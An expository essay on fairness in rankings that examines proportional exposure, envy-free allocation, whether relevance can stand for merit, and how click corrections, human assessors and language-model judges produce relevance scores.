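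Do and colleagues propose judging a ranking by its generalised Lorenz curves. Each curve shows the benefit of the worst-off person, then the combined benefit of the two worst-off, and so on. For the songs, proportional exposure gives 0.75, 1.5 and 3, while best-first ranking gives 1, 2 and 3. The best-first values are never lower, so best-first ranking is better for the worst-off without reducing the total. In their view, a ranking is fair if no other ranking improves the curve for searchers or for items without lowering the other curve at some point.

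They find such rankings by applying a function with diminishing returns, such as a logarithm, to everyone's benefits and maximising a weighted sum of the results. An extra unit of benefit then counts for more if it goes to someone who has little. On listening records from about 1,900 users of the music site Last.fm, one such ranking beat a proportional one on both curves.

This approach is better at avoiding pointless losses, but it ignores merit on the items' side. A bad song's exposure counts as much as a good song's, and quality matters only through its value to listeners. The platform must also decide how much weight to give items and how strongly to favour the worst-off. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) extends the method to another family of functions, also with settings for how much to redistribute. In *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure*,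 Usunier, Do and Dohmatob offer a fast algorithm for either this goal or proportional exposure, and leave the choice to the practitioner.

### Envy between items

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, go further in criticising the proportional rule, which one of them had helped to introduce. They write that nobody has given a principled justification for making exposure proportional to merit, merit squared or any other function of merit. They also argue that the rule can leave an item worse off than a random order would.

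Their example has two users, two items and one visible place. The first user finds item 1 relevant with probability 0.8 and item 2 with probability 0.3. For the second user, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. An item's impact is the expected number of users who see it and find it relevant.

| Policy | Impact of item 1 | Impact of item 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best first | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
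| Proportional exposure | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Saito and Joachims's method | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The total relevances are 1.3 and 0.7, so proportional exposure gives 0.7 units to item 2. The most useful way to do that is to show item 2 only to the second user, 70% of the time. Item 2's impact is then 0.28, which is less than the 0.35 it would get from a coin toss or the 0.42 it would get with item 1's exposure.

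Saito and Joachims propose two conditions from fair division, the branch of economics that studies how to share goods among people who value them differently. No item should be better off with another item's exposure (envy-freeness), and no item should have less impact than in a random order. To meet these conditions, they maximise the product of the items' impacts instead of the sum. The product is zero if any item has no impact, so the method gives every item some impact. In the example, it shows item 1 to the first user and item 2 to the second. The total impact is only slightly lower than under proportional exposure, and neither item would gain by trading places. When there are more visible places, the method guarantees the two conditions only approximately, and only if each item has enough close substitutes.

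The paper also reports simulations with 100 users and 50 items. When a few items were very popular, 40% of items had at least 10% less impact under proportional exposure than in a random order. That share was 80% under best-first ranking and zero under the paper's own method.

These results are useful for platforms whose users want different things, because the method can show each item to the users who value it most. Comparison with a random order is a more questionable test of fairness. A random order gives every item equal exposure, and anyone who thinks better items deserve more exposure has no reason to treat that as the minimum every item should get.

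The method also loses its advantage when searchers are interchangeable, as with the six job applicants. An item's relevance is then the same for every searcher, so the item would benefit from swapping exposure with any item that has more. Only equal exposure is therefore envy-free, and maximising the product of impacts leads to the same result. With ten strong items and a thousand weak ones, the weak items would get 99% of the exposure.

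Saito and Joachims offer a version that favours more relevant items, by raising each item's impact to the power of its merit^α before multiplying. The platform chooses α, and higher values make the ranking more useful to searchers. If searchers are interchangeable and the site shows one item at a time, the solution is

exposure(i) is proportional to merit(i)^α

Setting α to 1 gives the proportional rule, setting it to 2 gives exposure proportional to the square of merit, and very large values approach best-first ranking. Anyone using the method must still decide how steeply exposure should rise with merit.

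## Whether relevance is the right measure of merit

The merit functions that researchers have proposed all start from an item's relevance, whether they use it directly or raise it to a power. The fourth premise in the argument for proportional exposure is that they are right to do so, because merit in a ranking is relevance. We can test this premise separately by assuming that a site knows every item's relevance exactly.

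Researchers developed the concept of relevance to help searchers find useful results. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that fair-ranking researchers adopted it as a measure of worthiness for convenience, since earlier work on relevance was mostly about ranking accurately, not about what items deserve. They quote several papers that equate relevance with merit in passing. One describes "allocation of exposure based on merit (i.e, relevance)", and another refers to estimating "relevance to the user as a measure of merit".

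If an item's worthiness is the value of giving it attention, that value depends on who is meant to benefit. Job seekers benefit when employers who are likely to hire them see their profiles. Employers benefit from seeing qualified people who will stay. The hiring site may want something else, such as more time spent on its pages. Relevance usually reflects the value to the searcher, in this case the employer.

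### Merit, desert and need

People who say that an applicant should come first can have different reasons in mind:

- Usefulness: showing this person serves the searcher's goals.
- Qualification: this person has the skills that the job requires.
- Desert: this person has earned the place through effort or contribution.
- Need: this person would gain most from the place, or suffer most without it.

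Relevance is closest to usefulness. *Relative notions of fairness*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, also defines merit this way, as the qualities that help an institution advance its goals, and shows that this definition excludes little. An employer might want people who will accept a very low salary, and the applicants with the most merit would then be those willing to work for the least pay. If most employers on a site searched with that goal, proportional exposure would favour whoever was most desperate for work.

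The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) gives an example in which the more useful candidate is the less qualified one. Daryl is faster, more careful and more collegial than John. The other workers at the widget factory are racists, so Daryl would make fewer widgets there than John would, yet Daryl is still the better candidate. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin once wrote that black skin counts as merit if it helps a doctor do a job better. He later withdrew this and compared skin colour to height, which may help someone contribute on a basketball court without being a merit.

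What people deserve depends on what they have done. *Relative notions of fairness* compares a student who worked hard for high grades with one who skipped classes and got middling ones. Even if both would be equally useful to an employer, the first seems to deserve the job more. The chapter uses the same principle to explain why women who plan to have children should have the same chance as other applicants with the same preparation, even if an employer expects them to take more leave. An employer who cares about leave might find these women less relevant, and a site that allocates exposure by relevance would then give them less than they deserve.

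Serving employers well may be a way of deserving attention, but relevance can establish at most what Napoletano (2024), in *Meritocracy, meritocratic education, and equality of opportunity*, calls institutional desert. This kind of desert comes from furthering an institution's aims, whatever they are, and it can conflict with moral desert. A hitman who outperforms his colleagues deserves a raise by the standards of his crime syndicate, but morally he deserves punishment.

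This matters for the proportional rule because, on Napoletano's account, only moral desert has to be proportional. A musician might institutionally deserve a million dollars, a new lawnmower or loud applause for the same performance, depending on who organised the competition. So even if applicants deserve attention for being what employers want, they don't necessarily deserve it in proportion to how many employers want them.

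Need is the standard furthest from relevance. Two applicants may be equally relevant even if one has three other offers and the other has been out of work for a year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Miller thinks that desert, equality and need each apply to a different kind of relationship, and that desert applies where people cooperate for practical purposes. Hiring seems to be that kind of relationship, so on his view a job site could reasonably ignore need.

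### When prejudice counts as merit

In a footnote to the example of the six applicants, Singh and Joachims grant that gender bias among 3% of employers could explain the men's small lead, but they leave that problem aside. It is a serious problem for the fourth premise, and a bias of that size fits the numbers in their example exactly.

Relevance here is the share of employers who find a candidate relevant, and each woman's relevance is 0.03 lower than that of one of the men. If 3% of employers would have found all three women relevant but reject them for being women, the women are exactly as suitable as the men. Proportional exposure still gives them 3.8% less attention, and the premise implies that they merit less of it.

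The relevance scores in this case contain no error, since 77% of employers do want the first woman. That would be equally true if the other 3% preferred the men for a good reason, such as needing a programming language that only the men knew. The scores measure how many employers want an applicant but not why, so more accurate scores would not help.

The effect grows with the amount of prejudice. For example, a site that shows one applicant at a time might have two equally good applicants, a man and a woman. Unprejudiced employers find each of them relevant 80% of the time. Prejudiced employers judge the man the same way but always reject the woman.

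| Prejudiced employers | Woman's relevance | Her exposure, compared with the man's | How often employers choose her, compared with the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.776 | 3% less | 6% less |
| 10% | 0.72 | 10% less | 19% less |
| 30% | 0.56 | 30% less | 51% less |

With equal exposure, employers would choose her 3%, 10% or 30% less often than the man. Proportional exposure widens the gap because the site also reduces her exposure, even in searches by unprejudiced employers.

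Best-first ranking is much worse in this example because it would never show the woman, even if only 3% of employers were prejudiced. That is a good reason to prefer proportional exposure, but it doesn't justify treating employers' prejudice as a lack of merit on her part.

A defender of the premise could redefine relevance as how well an applicant would serve an employer, whatever the employer thinks. A prejudiced employer who rejects a good engineer has then made a mistake. This handles the case in the footnote, but it abandons the definition that Singh and Joachims use, and the site would have to overrule employers about their own needs. The redefinition also fails in Daryl's factory, where other people's racism actually makes him less productive.

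Philosophers use the term "reaction qualifications" for qualities that count because of how other people react to them. Wisniewska (2024), in *Merit and Reaction Qualifications*, discusses a shoe shop where a white salesperson would sell more shoes than a black one because the customers are prejudiced. She argues that race isn't merit here, because it is not part of a salesperson's job. A skilled blackmailer might also sell a lot of shoes, but nobody would call blackmail a qualification for the work. On her account, a reaction counts towards merit only if applicants could reasonably expect selectors to consider it and if considering it would not be discriminatory. To apply this test, a site's operators would have to ask why employers prefer one applicant to another.

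Employers may not be able to say why they prefer an applicant. In three studies reported in *Constructed Criteria*, participants assigned male and female applicants to gender-stereotypical jobs. They decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender had, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning an applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared. A job site could copy this by asking employers to state and weigh their requirements before it shows them any applicants, although employers could still write requirements that favour men in general.

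### New sellers, musicians and news sources

Relevance and merit can differ even without prejudice, because past exposure can affect relevance. Suppose two shops sell the same lamp at the same price. One has hundreds of reviews and would satisfy 90% of shoppers, while the other is new, has no reviews and would satisfy 60%. These figures correctly measure relevance, since shoppers have good reason to be cautious about a shop with no reviews. But the older shop got its reviews from earlier exposure, so allocating future exposure by relevance rewards it for having been seen before.

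Napoletano argues that merit makes people morally deserving only if they competed on fair terms, and gives the example of a sprinter who starts a 100-metre race at the 80-metre line. The older shop may have earned its good reviews, but the new shop has had no chance to earn any. When one shop appears at a time, best-first ranking would give the new shop no attention. Proportional exposure would at least give it 40%, which should bring it some reviews.

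Counting a musician's listeners leaves out how much they care. Suppose 10% of listeners would pay $50 for one singer's album and nobody else would want it, while 60% would pay $1 for another's. By share of listeners, the second singer is six times as relevant. By willingness to pay, which some meritocrats use to measure people's economic contribution, the first is worth an average of $5 across all listeners and the second $0.60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another measure, consumer surplus, which is the difference between what people would pay for something and its price. This can give a different answer from willingness to pay, because a product that people value highly may also be expensive.

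People can also disagree about which reactions to a musician should count toward merit. Wisniewska imagines a record label choosing between two equally talented performers, one of whom is more conventionally attractive and would sell more records. She thinks looks are part of a performer's merit because people generally understand them to be part of the job, even if that standard is unjust. She says that on Andrew Mason's rival view, looks probably shouldn't count, because counting them would unfairly disadvantage some performers. Listeners' choices reflect looks as well as sound, so a music service that uses relevance as its measure of merit takes a side in this dispute.

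Singh and Joachims tried their method on news articles, with readers' ratings as the measure of relevance and two news sources as the groups. Readers may rate an article highly because it is accurate or because it tells them what they already believe, and the difference matters even to people who never read it. Singh and Joachims also suggest a reason for fairness to speakers that doesn't involve merit, which is to give them access to willing listeners. Relevance suits that aim, since it measures how many people are willing to listen, but it is a poor measure of merit for anyone who thinks a news source earns attention by being accurate.

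### Merit as whatever serves the decision-maker

Kasy and Abebe (2021), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, make a more general objection. They argue that leading definitions of fairness equate merit with whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity, and require only equal treatment for people of equal merit. By these definitions, an employer who can predict productivity perfectly and hires everyone whose productivity exceeds the wage is fair. Any inequality that serves the employer's goal counts as justified, whatever caused the differences in merit.

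They illustrate this with an employer who at first cannot tell who is qualified. To add numbers to their example, suppose 80% of men and 60% of women are qualified, and the employer hires everyone because the average worker in each group is worth the wage. Predictive parity, a common test of fairness, requires the people hired from each group to have the same average merit. The employer fails this test because the men hired are more often qualified than the women.

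Then the employer gets a perfect test of ability and hires only qualified people. The employer now meets the fairness standard, since everyone hired from either group is qualified. But 20% of men and 40% of women have lost their jobs, so inequality has increased both overall and between the groups. Kasy and Abebe also count this as a loss of welfare, although their measure includes only the workers, not others who benefit from having qualified people do the work.

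They found a similar pattern in data from Compas, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They estimated how jail time would change if the scores were adjusted by one point in favour of black defendants and one point against white defendants, and if the scores predicted reoffending perfectly.

| Scores | Gap in reoffending between black and white defendants rated medium or high risk | Gap in average jail time | Spread of jail time (middle half of defendants) |
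|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 12 points | 12.2 days | 23.8 days |
| Actual | 4 points | 23.5 days | 25.0 days |
| Perfectly accurate | 0 points | 23.0 days | 59.9 days |

The perfectly accurate scores pass the fairness test, but they leave the racial gap in jail time almost the same as under the actual scores and greatly widen the differences among defendants. These estimates assume that defendants with the same recorded characteristics received higher or lower scores as if by chance, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

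Part of this objection doesn't apply to proportional exposure. The sorted list serves employers best, but it breaks the proportional rule for the six applicants, so a site can't satisfy the rule just by pursuing employers' goals efficiently. However, any difference in relevance still justifies a difference in exposure under the rule, which leaves it open to Williams's objection about inherited advantage.

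Kasy and Abebe also ask who gets to choose the goal. They work backwards from decisions to the weight that each person's welfare would need for those decisions to be the best ones. Suppose an opportunity costs $20 to provide, and an institution gives it to someone who would gain $40 but refuses someone who would gain $80. These decisions promote welfare best only if each dollar gained by the first person has a weight of at least 0.5 and each dollar gained by the second has a weight of at most 0.25. A site could use the same method to find out whose interests its rankings favour, but it would need to know how much each person gains from exposure.

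### Replies in defence of relevance

Biega and colleagues defend relevance on practical grounds, calling the system's predictions the "currently best available ground truth" for worthiness. This is a fair reply to someone who demands a perfect measure, because platforms rarely have anything better for millions of items. It doesn't answer the case of the prejudiced employers, though, where the site predicts relevance perfectly but relevance itself includes the employers' prejudice. Biega and colleagues also say that equity can account for differences in effort, productivity or contribution, all of which relevance may reflect but doesn't measure directly.

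Another reply is that searchers have claims too. Singh and Joachims think books in a library have much weaker rights against a reader than job candidates have against an employer. An employer who needs an accountant with a particular credential has good reason to see people who hold it, even if one group holds it more often.

But a fair-ranking system can respect searchers' interests without using relevance as merit. Singh and Joachims's method uses relevance both to measure the usefulness that the site maximises and to determine how much exposure each item is due under the fairness condition. A site could keep relevance as the measure of usefulness and use another measure of merit in the fairness condition.

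In the example of the equally good man and woman, where 30% of employers are prejudiced, the site could set both applicants' merit at 0.80 and show each half the time. Employers would then find the displayed applicant relevant 68% of the time, compared with 70% under exposure proportional to relevance. Only the prejudiced employers would be worse off, since the others do equally well with either applicant. A prejudiced employer's wish to avoid women seems a poor reason to limit how often other employers see them.

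The best reply may be that under any other standard, someone has to define merit, and a platform with that power may favour its own products or its biggest customers. Relevance spreads the power among many searchers, which helps explain why many supporters of search neutrality want results ranked by relevance alone. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) proposes that experts in each field work out what can be inferred about merit from the available data, and that computer scientists derive fair rankings from those conclusions. This seems sensible for jobs with agreed standards, such as nursing, but it would be much harder to find acceptable experts on the merit of songs or political news.

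People also define relevance, however. Searchers supply the judgements, and the platform chooses which of their reactions to record and whether a click, a purchase or a long visit counts as success. Kasy and Abebe would add that this choice usually belongs to whoever owns the data and the algorithm. Relevance therefore has no special authority as a measure of merit, and the fact that someone has to define merit is a reason for platforms to say openly how they do it.

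### Proposals to adjust or replace relevance

The smallest change would be to keep relevance but exclude reactions that shouldn't count. If a site knew that 3% of employers rejected women on principle, it could leave their judgements out when calculating merit. The ranking could still be based on merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that giving preference to groups that selectors unconsciously undervalue would only ensure that selectors judged everyone on their merits. In practice, it would be hard to know which employers are prejudiced, and by how much.

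*Equity vs. Equality* makes a larger change by considering what each provider wants from a ranking. Established brands often care most about profit and about turning views into sales, while new brands are usually keener to be seen. The paper therefore gives each provider one value for being seen and another for making a sale. It applies the click model described earlier to purchases, so the provider's expected gain is

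gain = exposure × (value of being seen + relevance × value of a sale)

The paper calls a ranking fair if every provider has the same ratio of gain to target. This becomes the proportional-exposure rule if being seen is worth 1 to every provider, a sale adds nothing to that, and the target is average relevance. The paper reports that its algorithm, EquityRank, balanced usefulness and fairness better than existing methods in simulations.

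The formula doesn't necessarily help new sellers. Suppose two brands each have one item, with a relevance of 0.5 and the same target. The new brand assigns a value of 0.8 to being seen and 0.4 to a sale, so it gains 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0 from each unit of exposure. The established brand assigns 0.1 to being seen and 0.8 to a sale, so it gains 0.5. To make their gains equal, the site has to give the established brand twice as much exposure, even though the new brand values being seen more.

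The platform can correct this by giving the new brand a higher target, but the formula doesn't determine what the target should be. For the new brand to get twice the established brand's exposure, its target would have to be four times as high. Providers would also have a reason to understate how much they value being seen, since a lower value entitles them to more exposure. The paper suggests estimating these values from prices, production costs and the fees that providers are willing to pay for promotion. That would make it harder to lie, but it would measure commercial preferences rather than need. A struggling shop and a wealthy company launching a new brand could both be eager for exposure, though only the shop might close without it.

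## How relevance scores are produced and how well they measure merit

The last premise in the argument for proportional exposure is that the system's relevance scores measure relevance well enough, and equally well for every group. A site has to estimate how relevant each item is, although so far we have mostly assumed that it knows. It can base the estimate on searchers' clicks, on judgements by people or language models, or on the text of the query and the item. Each method makes its own kinds of error, and some errors that barely affect the order of a list greatly change how much attention each item gets when attention is divided in proportion to the scores.

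### Correcting clicks for position

Clicks are cheap to collect and come from searchers, but counting them can give a misleading measure of relevance. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes a news site that shows 20 articles in random order to its first reader and from then on sorts them by how many people have read them. Whichever article the first reader opens goes to the top, where more people see it and open it. The counts never come to reflect the share of readers who want each article, no matter how many readers visit.

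The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting, which Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, adapted from statistics to deal with position bias. An item's propensity is the chance that a searcher looks at it, and the method divides each click by the propensity at the time. For a single item, the formula that Morik and colleagues use is

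score(i) = (1 / T) × sum over all searches t of click(i, t) / p(i, t)

Here T is the number of searches, click(i, t) is 1 if the searcher clicked on item i in search t and 0 otherwise, and p(i, t) is the weight of item i's position in that search.

Suppose 60% of employers would find an applicant relevant. She appears in 1,000 searches, 400 times in first place, where every employer looks (a propensity of 1), and 600 times in third place, where half of them look (a propensity of 0.5). She can expect 240 clicks from first place and 180 from third, so her raw click rate is 0.42. The correction divides each click by the propensity of its position, so a click from third place counts twice. Her score is then (240 + 360) / 1,000, or 0.60. This works because an item's chance of a click is its propensity times its relevance. It can't work for an item that nobody sees, since its propensity is zero.

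The site also has to estimate the weights. Joachims and colleagues did this on a search engine for scientific articles. They moved the top result to a random place among the first 21, swapping it with the result there, and compared how often people clicked on it in each position. The smallest weight was about 0.12, compared with 1 for first place.

Other researchers use quite different weights. Under the standard logarithmic curve, a click in tenth place counts 3.5 times as much as one in first place. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) divides clicks by weights of (1/position)^η, where η sets how severe the bias is. With η at 1, a tenth-place click counts ten times as much as one in first place. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) settled on 2.51 times for clicks from a real search engine, after automatic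 methods produced weights that did not fall with position. An applicant who is always in tenth place and gets clicks in 10% of searches would therefore score 0.25, 0.35 or 1.0, depending on the curve.

Even a good curve of attention by position describes only the average page. Heuss and colleagues point out that items that stand out from their neighbours draw more attention than their position suggests, so correcting for position overestimates their relevance. In a list of scholarly articles, this could happen to a paper with an unusually high citation count.

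People also click by mistake, or click on something that turns out to be useless. Joachims and colleagues allow for this with two probabilities: a searcher who looks at a relevant item clicks on it with probability a, and one who looks at an irrelevant item clicks with a smaller probability b. They prove that, with enough data, their method still finds the best ranking system. But an item's expected score becomes

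expected score = b + (a − b) × relevance

This score rises with relevance, so the items stay in the right order and best-first ranking would not change, but the ratios between the items do. In most of their simulations a was 1 and b was 0.1. Relevances of 0.9 and 0.02 would then become scores of 0.91 and 0.118, and the better item would look about 8 times as relevant as the other instead of 45. In the earlier example of ten strong items and a thousand weak ones, exposure proportional to these scores would give the weak items 93% of the attention instead of 69%.

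Scores can be erratic when clicks are few, because dividing by a small weight lets one lucky click at the bottom of a list count for a lot. Engineers therefore often replace very small weights with a chosen minimum, and Joachims and colleagues found that this improved rankings learned from small datasets. But it also lowers the scores of items in positions whose true weight is below the minimum. If the true weight is 0.1 and the minimum is 0.2, an item in that position gets half the score it should.

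### Human judges, text matching and learned models

A site can also pay people to judge relevance. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe how this works at TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. The organisers break each complex question into parts, and assessors grade passages by how many parts they cover:

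| Grade | What the passage covers |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to do with the question |
| 1 | Related, but answers no part |
| 2 | One part |
| 3 | Two or three parts |
| 4 | Four or more parts |

These grades put passages in a sensible order, but nobody designed them to divide exposure. If exposure were proportional to grade, a passage that answers no part of the question would get half as much as a passage that answers one part. A passage that answers eight parts would get only twice as much as the passage that answers one.

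Human judgement is also slow. In *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues, 2026), four auditors at Brazil's federal audit court took about a month to judge 812 of some 666,000 possible pairs of queries and legal documents. Joachims and colleagues note that evaluators typically treat unjudged items as irrelevant. Under the proportional rule, those items would be due no exposure. Judges must also guess what different people meant by the same query.

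Text matching scores an item by comparing its words, or in newer versions its meaning, with those of the query. It can score a new item immediately, but it measures whether the item is on topic rather than how good it is. Two applicants who list the same skills could get the same score even if one is much better at the job.

Most large systems combine such signals in a learned model, which trains on clicks or labels and then predicts scores for items that have neither. Many of these models learn only to rank more relevant items above less relevant ones. Adding 10 to every score would change neither the order nor the training error, but scores of 2 and 1 would become 12 and 11, and their ratio would fall from 2 to 1.09. Morik and colleagues warn that the scores from standard ranking models "don't necessarily have a meaning".

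### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models instead of human assessors to judge relevance. Most studies report the models' agreement with people as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

Fernandes and colleagues had three language models grade the same 812 pairs as the auditors, and got kappas between 0.32 and 0.53. On a scale from 0 to 2, the models' grades were off by 0.46 to 0.66 on average and tended to be too high. *TRUE* (2025) reports kappas of roughly 0.20 to 0.45 for its method. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) found that language models seemed to grade consistently, but more leniently than people did. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), an older kind of learned ranking model did no better, with kappas from 0.25 to 0.43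 on five TREC datasets.

This kind of leniency compresses the ratios between scores, as mistaken clicks do. If a model gives 1.5 to a document that deserves 1, the document's due exposure rises from half to three quarters of that of a document with the top grade of 2.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*. On a scale from 0 to 3, the models gave 45% to 67% of passages a higher grade than TREC's assessors had. In yes-or-no judgements, every model was over 95% confident on average even when it was wrong. When the researchers put the query at the start of irrelevant passages, one model gave most of them the top grade, though two others were less affected. An applicant could try the same trick by copying an employer's wording into a profile. Larger models would probably do better, but Yu and colleagues did not test any.

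The same models were better at ranking passages. Shown two passages of different quality, they changed their choice in 24% to 45% of cases when the passages switched places. When they made the same choice both times, they were right in about 85% to 93% of cases.

The most encouraging results are for a different task, comparing search systems to find the best one. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) scored each system on 27 topics, once with human judgements and once with a language model's. The two rankings of systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means identical. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reanalysed these results without the 15 weakest of the 75 systems and got 0.84, which means the two rankings ordered roughly 8% of pairs differently. One system scored 0.81 with the model's judgements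 but 0.63 with people's.

These comparisons average over many documents and queries, so individual errors can cancel out. In summarising this line of work, *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that agreement falls when researchers compare systems on single topics. A job applicant's exposure depends on their own score, and a high correlation between rankings of search systems is weak evidence that this score is right.

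### Construct validity

So far, this section has covered how well a score matches clicks or human judgements. Whether those measure the right thing is a separate question, which social scientists have long had methods for examining. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these methods to research on fair algorithms in *Measurement and Fairness*. They call something like merit a construct, an abstraction that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. That inference always involves assumptions.

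A measure is reliable if it gives similar results for similar inputs. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a formula for teacher effectiveness and 96 the next year. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to. For example, American hospitals have used software to choose which patients get extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, assuming that people with greater needs cost more. But black patients had cost less than white patients with comparable needs, because they had less access to care. Only 18% of the patients that one such model picked were black. More accurate predictions of cost would not have solved this. Clicks and reviews have a similar weakness as measures of merit, since they depend partly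 on the chances an item has had.

Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into several aspects and treat each as a matter of degree. Two are especially useful for judging relevance scores. Structural validity requires the relationships between measurements to match those between the things measured, including ratios if a rule depends on them. Convergent validity requires a measure to agree with other good measures of the same construct. Agreement is weak evidence of validity if the measures share a flaw, as when two tools for predicting crime both count arrests instead of crimes. Similarly, one language model's evaluation may support another's ranking only because both models are biased towards the same kind of text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses this framework to examine language models as judges more generally.

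### Five criteria for relevance scores

In "The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking", Balagopalan and colleagues, who include Jacobs, apply these ideas to proportional exposure. They list five criteria that relevance scores should meet before a site uses them to stand in for merit:

- Credibility: items with more merit get higher scores on average. If Alice is a better candidate than Bob, her score should usually be higher than his.
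- Consistency: scores settle down as the system gets more data. An applicant's score should barely change between the millionth click and the two-millionth.
- Stability: scores do not depend on irrelevant details of how the system ran. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point should not move an applicant from 0.8 to 0.5.
- Comparability: the ratio between two scores matches the ratio between the merits, merit(i) / merit(k) ≈ score(i) / score(k), for individuals or for group averages. If one seller has twice the merit of another, the first score should be twice the second.
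- Availability: every item has an unbiased score, and the scores as a whole are distributed as merit is. A new applicant whom no employer has seen fails this if the site relies on clicks alone.

A system can meet the first three criteria and still produce badly wrong scores. Scores that always converge to the same inflated values are consistent and stable, and they are credible as long as their order is right. The proportional rule depends most directly on comparability.

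### A test with simulated clicks

Balagopalan and colleagues then tested scores from corrected clicks on three datasets of 50,000 items each. Two were synthetic, with five grades of relevance and equal numbers of men and women. Relevance followed a bell curve in one and was skewed in the other, with 87% of items in the lowest grade. The third dataset consisted of Wikipedia articles that were either relevant or irrelevant to a single query, grouped by whether they were about Europe.

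In each of 500 rounds, simulated searchers clicked on items according to position and relevance, with a 10% chance of clicking on something irrelevant. A neural network learned from these clicks using inverse propensity weighting. The researchers repeated the process with ten random seeds and compared the network's scores with the true relevances. They assumed that true relevance equals merit.

The first three criteria held on every dataset. Median scores rose with the true grade, although scores in different grades overlapped considerably. The scores also converged. On the artificial data, an item's score varied between seeds by about 0.17 or 0.18 of the standard deviation of all the scores, compared with about 0.41 on the Wikipedia data.

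Comparability held for groups but failed for individuals:

| | Bell curve | Skewed | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between scores and true relevance | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Quality of the top ten results (1 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Group exposure ratio, using true relevance | 3.42 | 2.18 | 0.94 |
| Group exposure ratio, using the scores | 3.41 | 2.21 | 0.95 |
| The same after the more effective re-ranking | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.02 |

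The researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.3, and no dataset reached it. For groups, they required the ratio of average scores to be within 0.05 of the ratio of average true relevances, and all three datasets passed. This test was easy on the artificial data because the two groups were equally relevant by design, so random scores would also have given a ratio of about 1.

A rank correlation is an odd test of comparability because it depends only on order. If every score were the square of the true relevance, the correlation would be perfect even though the ratios were wrong. The low correlations therefore show that the order itself was poor, which is also bad for best-first ranking, as the quality of the top ten on the artificial datasets confirms. The threshold was also stricter for some datasets than for others. Because so many of the skewed items were tied in the lowest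 grade, even perfect continuous scores could not have had a correlation above about 0.59.

The network failed the availability test on all three datasets. It could score every item, but its scores were not distributed like the true relevances. According to the paper, this makes sense because the true relevances were graded while the scores were continuous. Almost any learned model would fail the test for the same reason.

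### The effect on measured fairness

Wrong scores could also lead a site's operators to overestimate how fair its ranking is. The group exposure ratio in the table is one group's exposure per unit of relevance divided by the other's, so a ratio of 1 is fair. Replacing true relevance with the scores changed the ratio by at most 0.03. The differences were statistically significant when the researchers compared the two ratios within each run, but they were much smaller than the variation between runs.

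The measure that Biega and colleagues introduced, which sums the gaps between each item's exposure and its relevance, changed by about 2% at most. It could hardly have changed more, because each ranking gave exposure to only ten of the 10,000 items in the test, leaving almost every item far below its share whichever relevance figures the researchers used.

Unequal group sizes had a larger effect. As one group grew from 50% to 90% of the skewed data, the error in the group ratio ranged from −0.10 to 0.12, and at some group sizes the ranking looked fairer than it was.

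Balagopalan and colleagues also tried two re-ranking algorithms from LinkedIn, setting each group's share of the top places according to its average score. Both generally moved the group ratio closer to 1, and the better one moved it much closer on the bell-curve data. But the algorithms only reorder items without making any individual's score more accurate, so they can't make individuals' scores comparable.

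Several features of the study limit how far its results apply to real sites. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and they say that meeting a criterion may be a matter of degree. Apart from some mistaken clicks, their simulated searchers behaved as the correction assumed, whereas real searchers are less predictable. On the other hand, the network had only two or three facts about each item, and a real site usually has many more. The researchers also treated true relevance as merit, so a site could pass all five tests and still reward qualities that employers should not be looking for.

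### Why proportional exposure needs better scores

Because best-first ranking uses only the order of the scores, a distortion that keeps the order intact leaves the list as it was. Under the proportional rule, the same distortion changes how attention is divided. Suppose two applicants have relevances of 0.9 and 0.6, and the site shows one at a time:

| What the site uses as its score | Scores | First applicant's share of exposure |
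|---|---|---|
| True relevance | 0.90 and 0.60 | 60% |
| Corrected clicks, with 10% mistaken clicks | 0.91 and 0.64 | 59% |
| Relevance plus 10 | 10.9 and 10.6 | 51% |

A distorted score has the same effect as a different merit function. Researchers at least choose a merit function openly, but a site that takes its scores from an ordinary ranking model gets one by accident. (Best-first ranking has a weakness of its own: if an error does swap two near-equals, the one who drops can lose a lot of exposure, while proportional exposure would barely change.)

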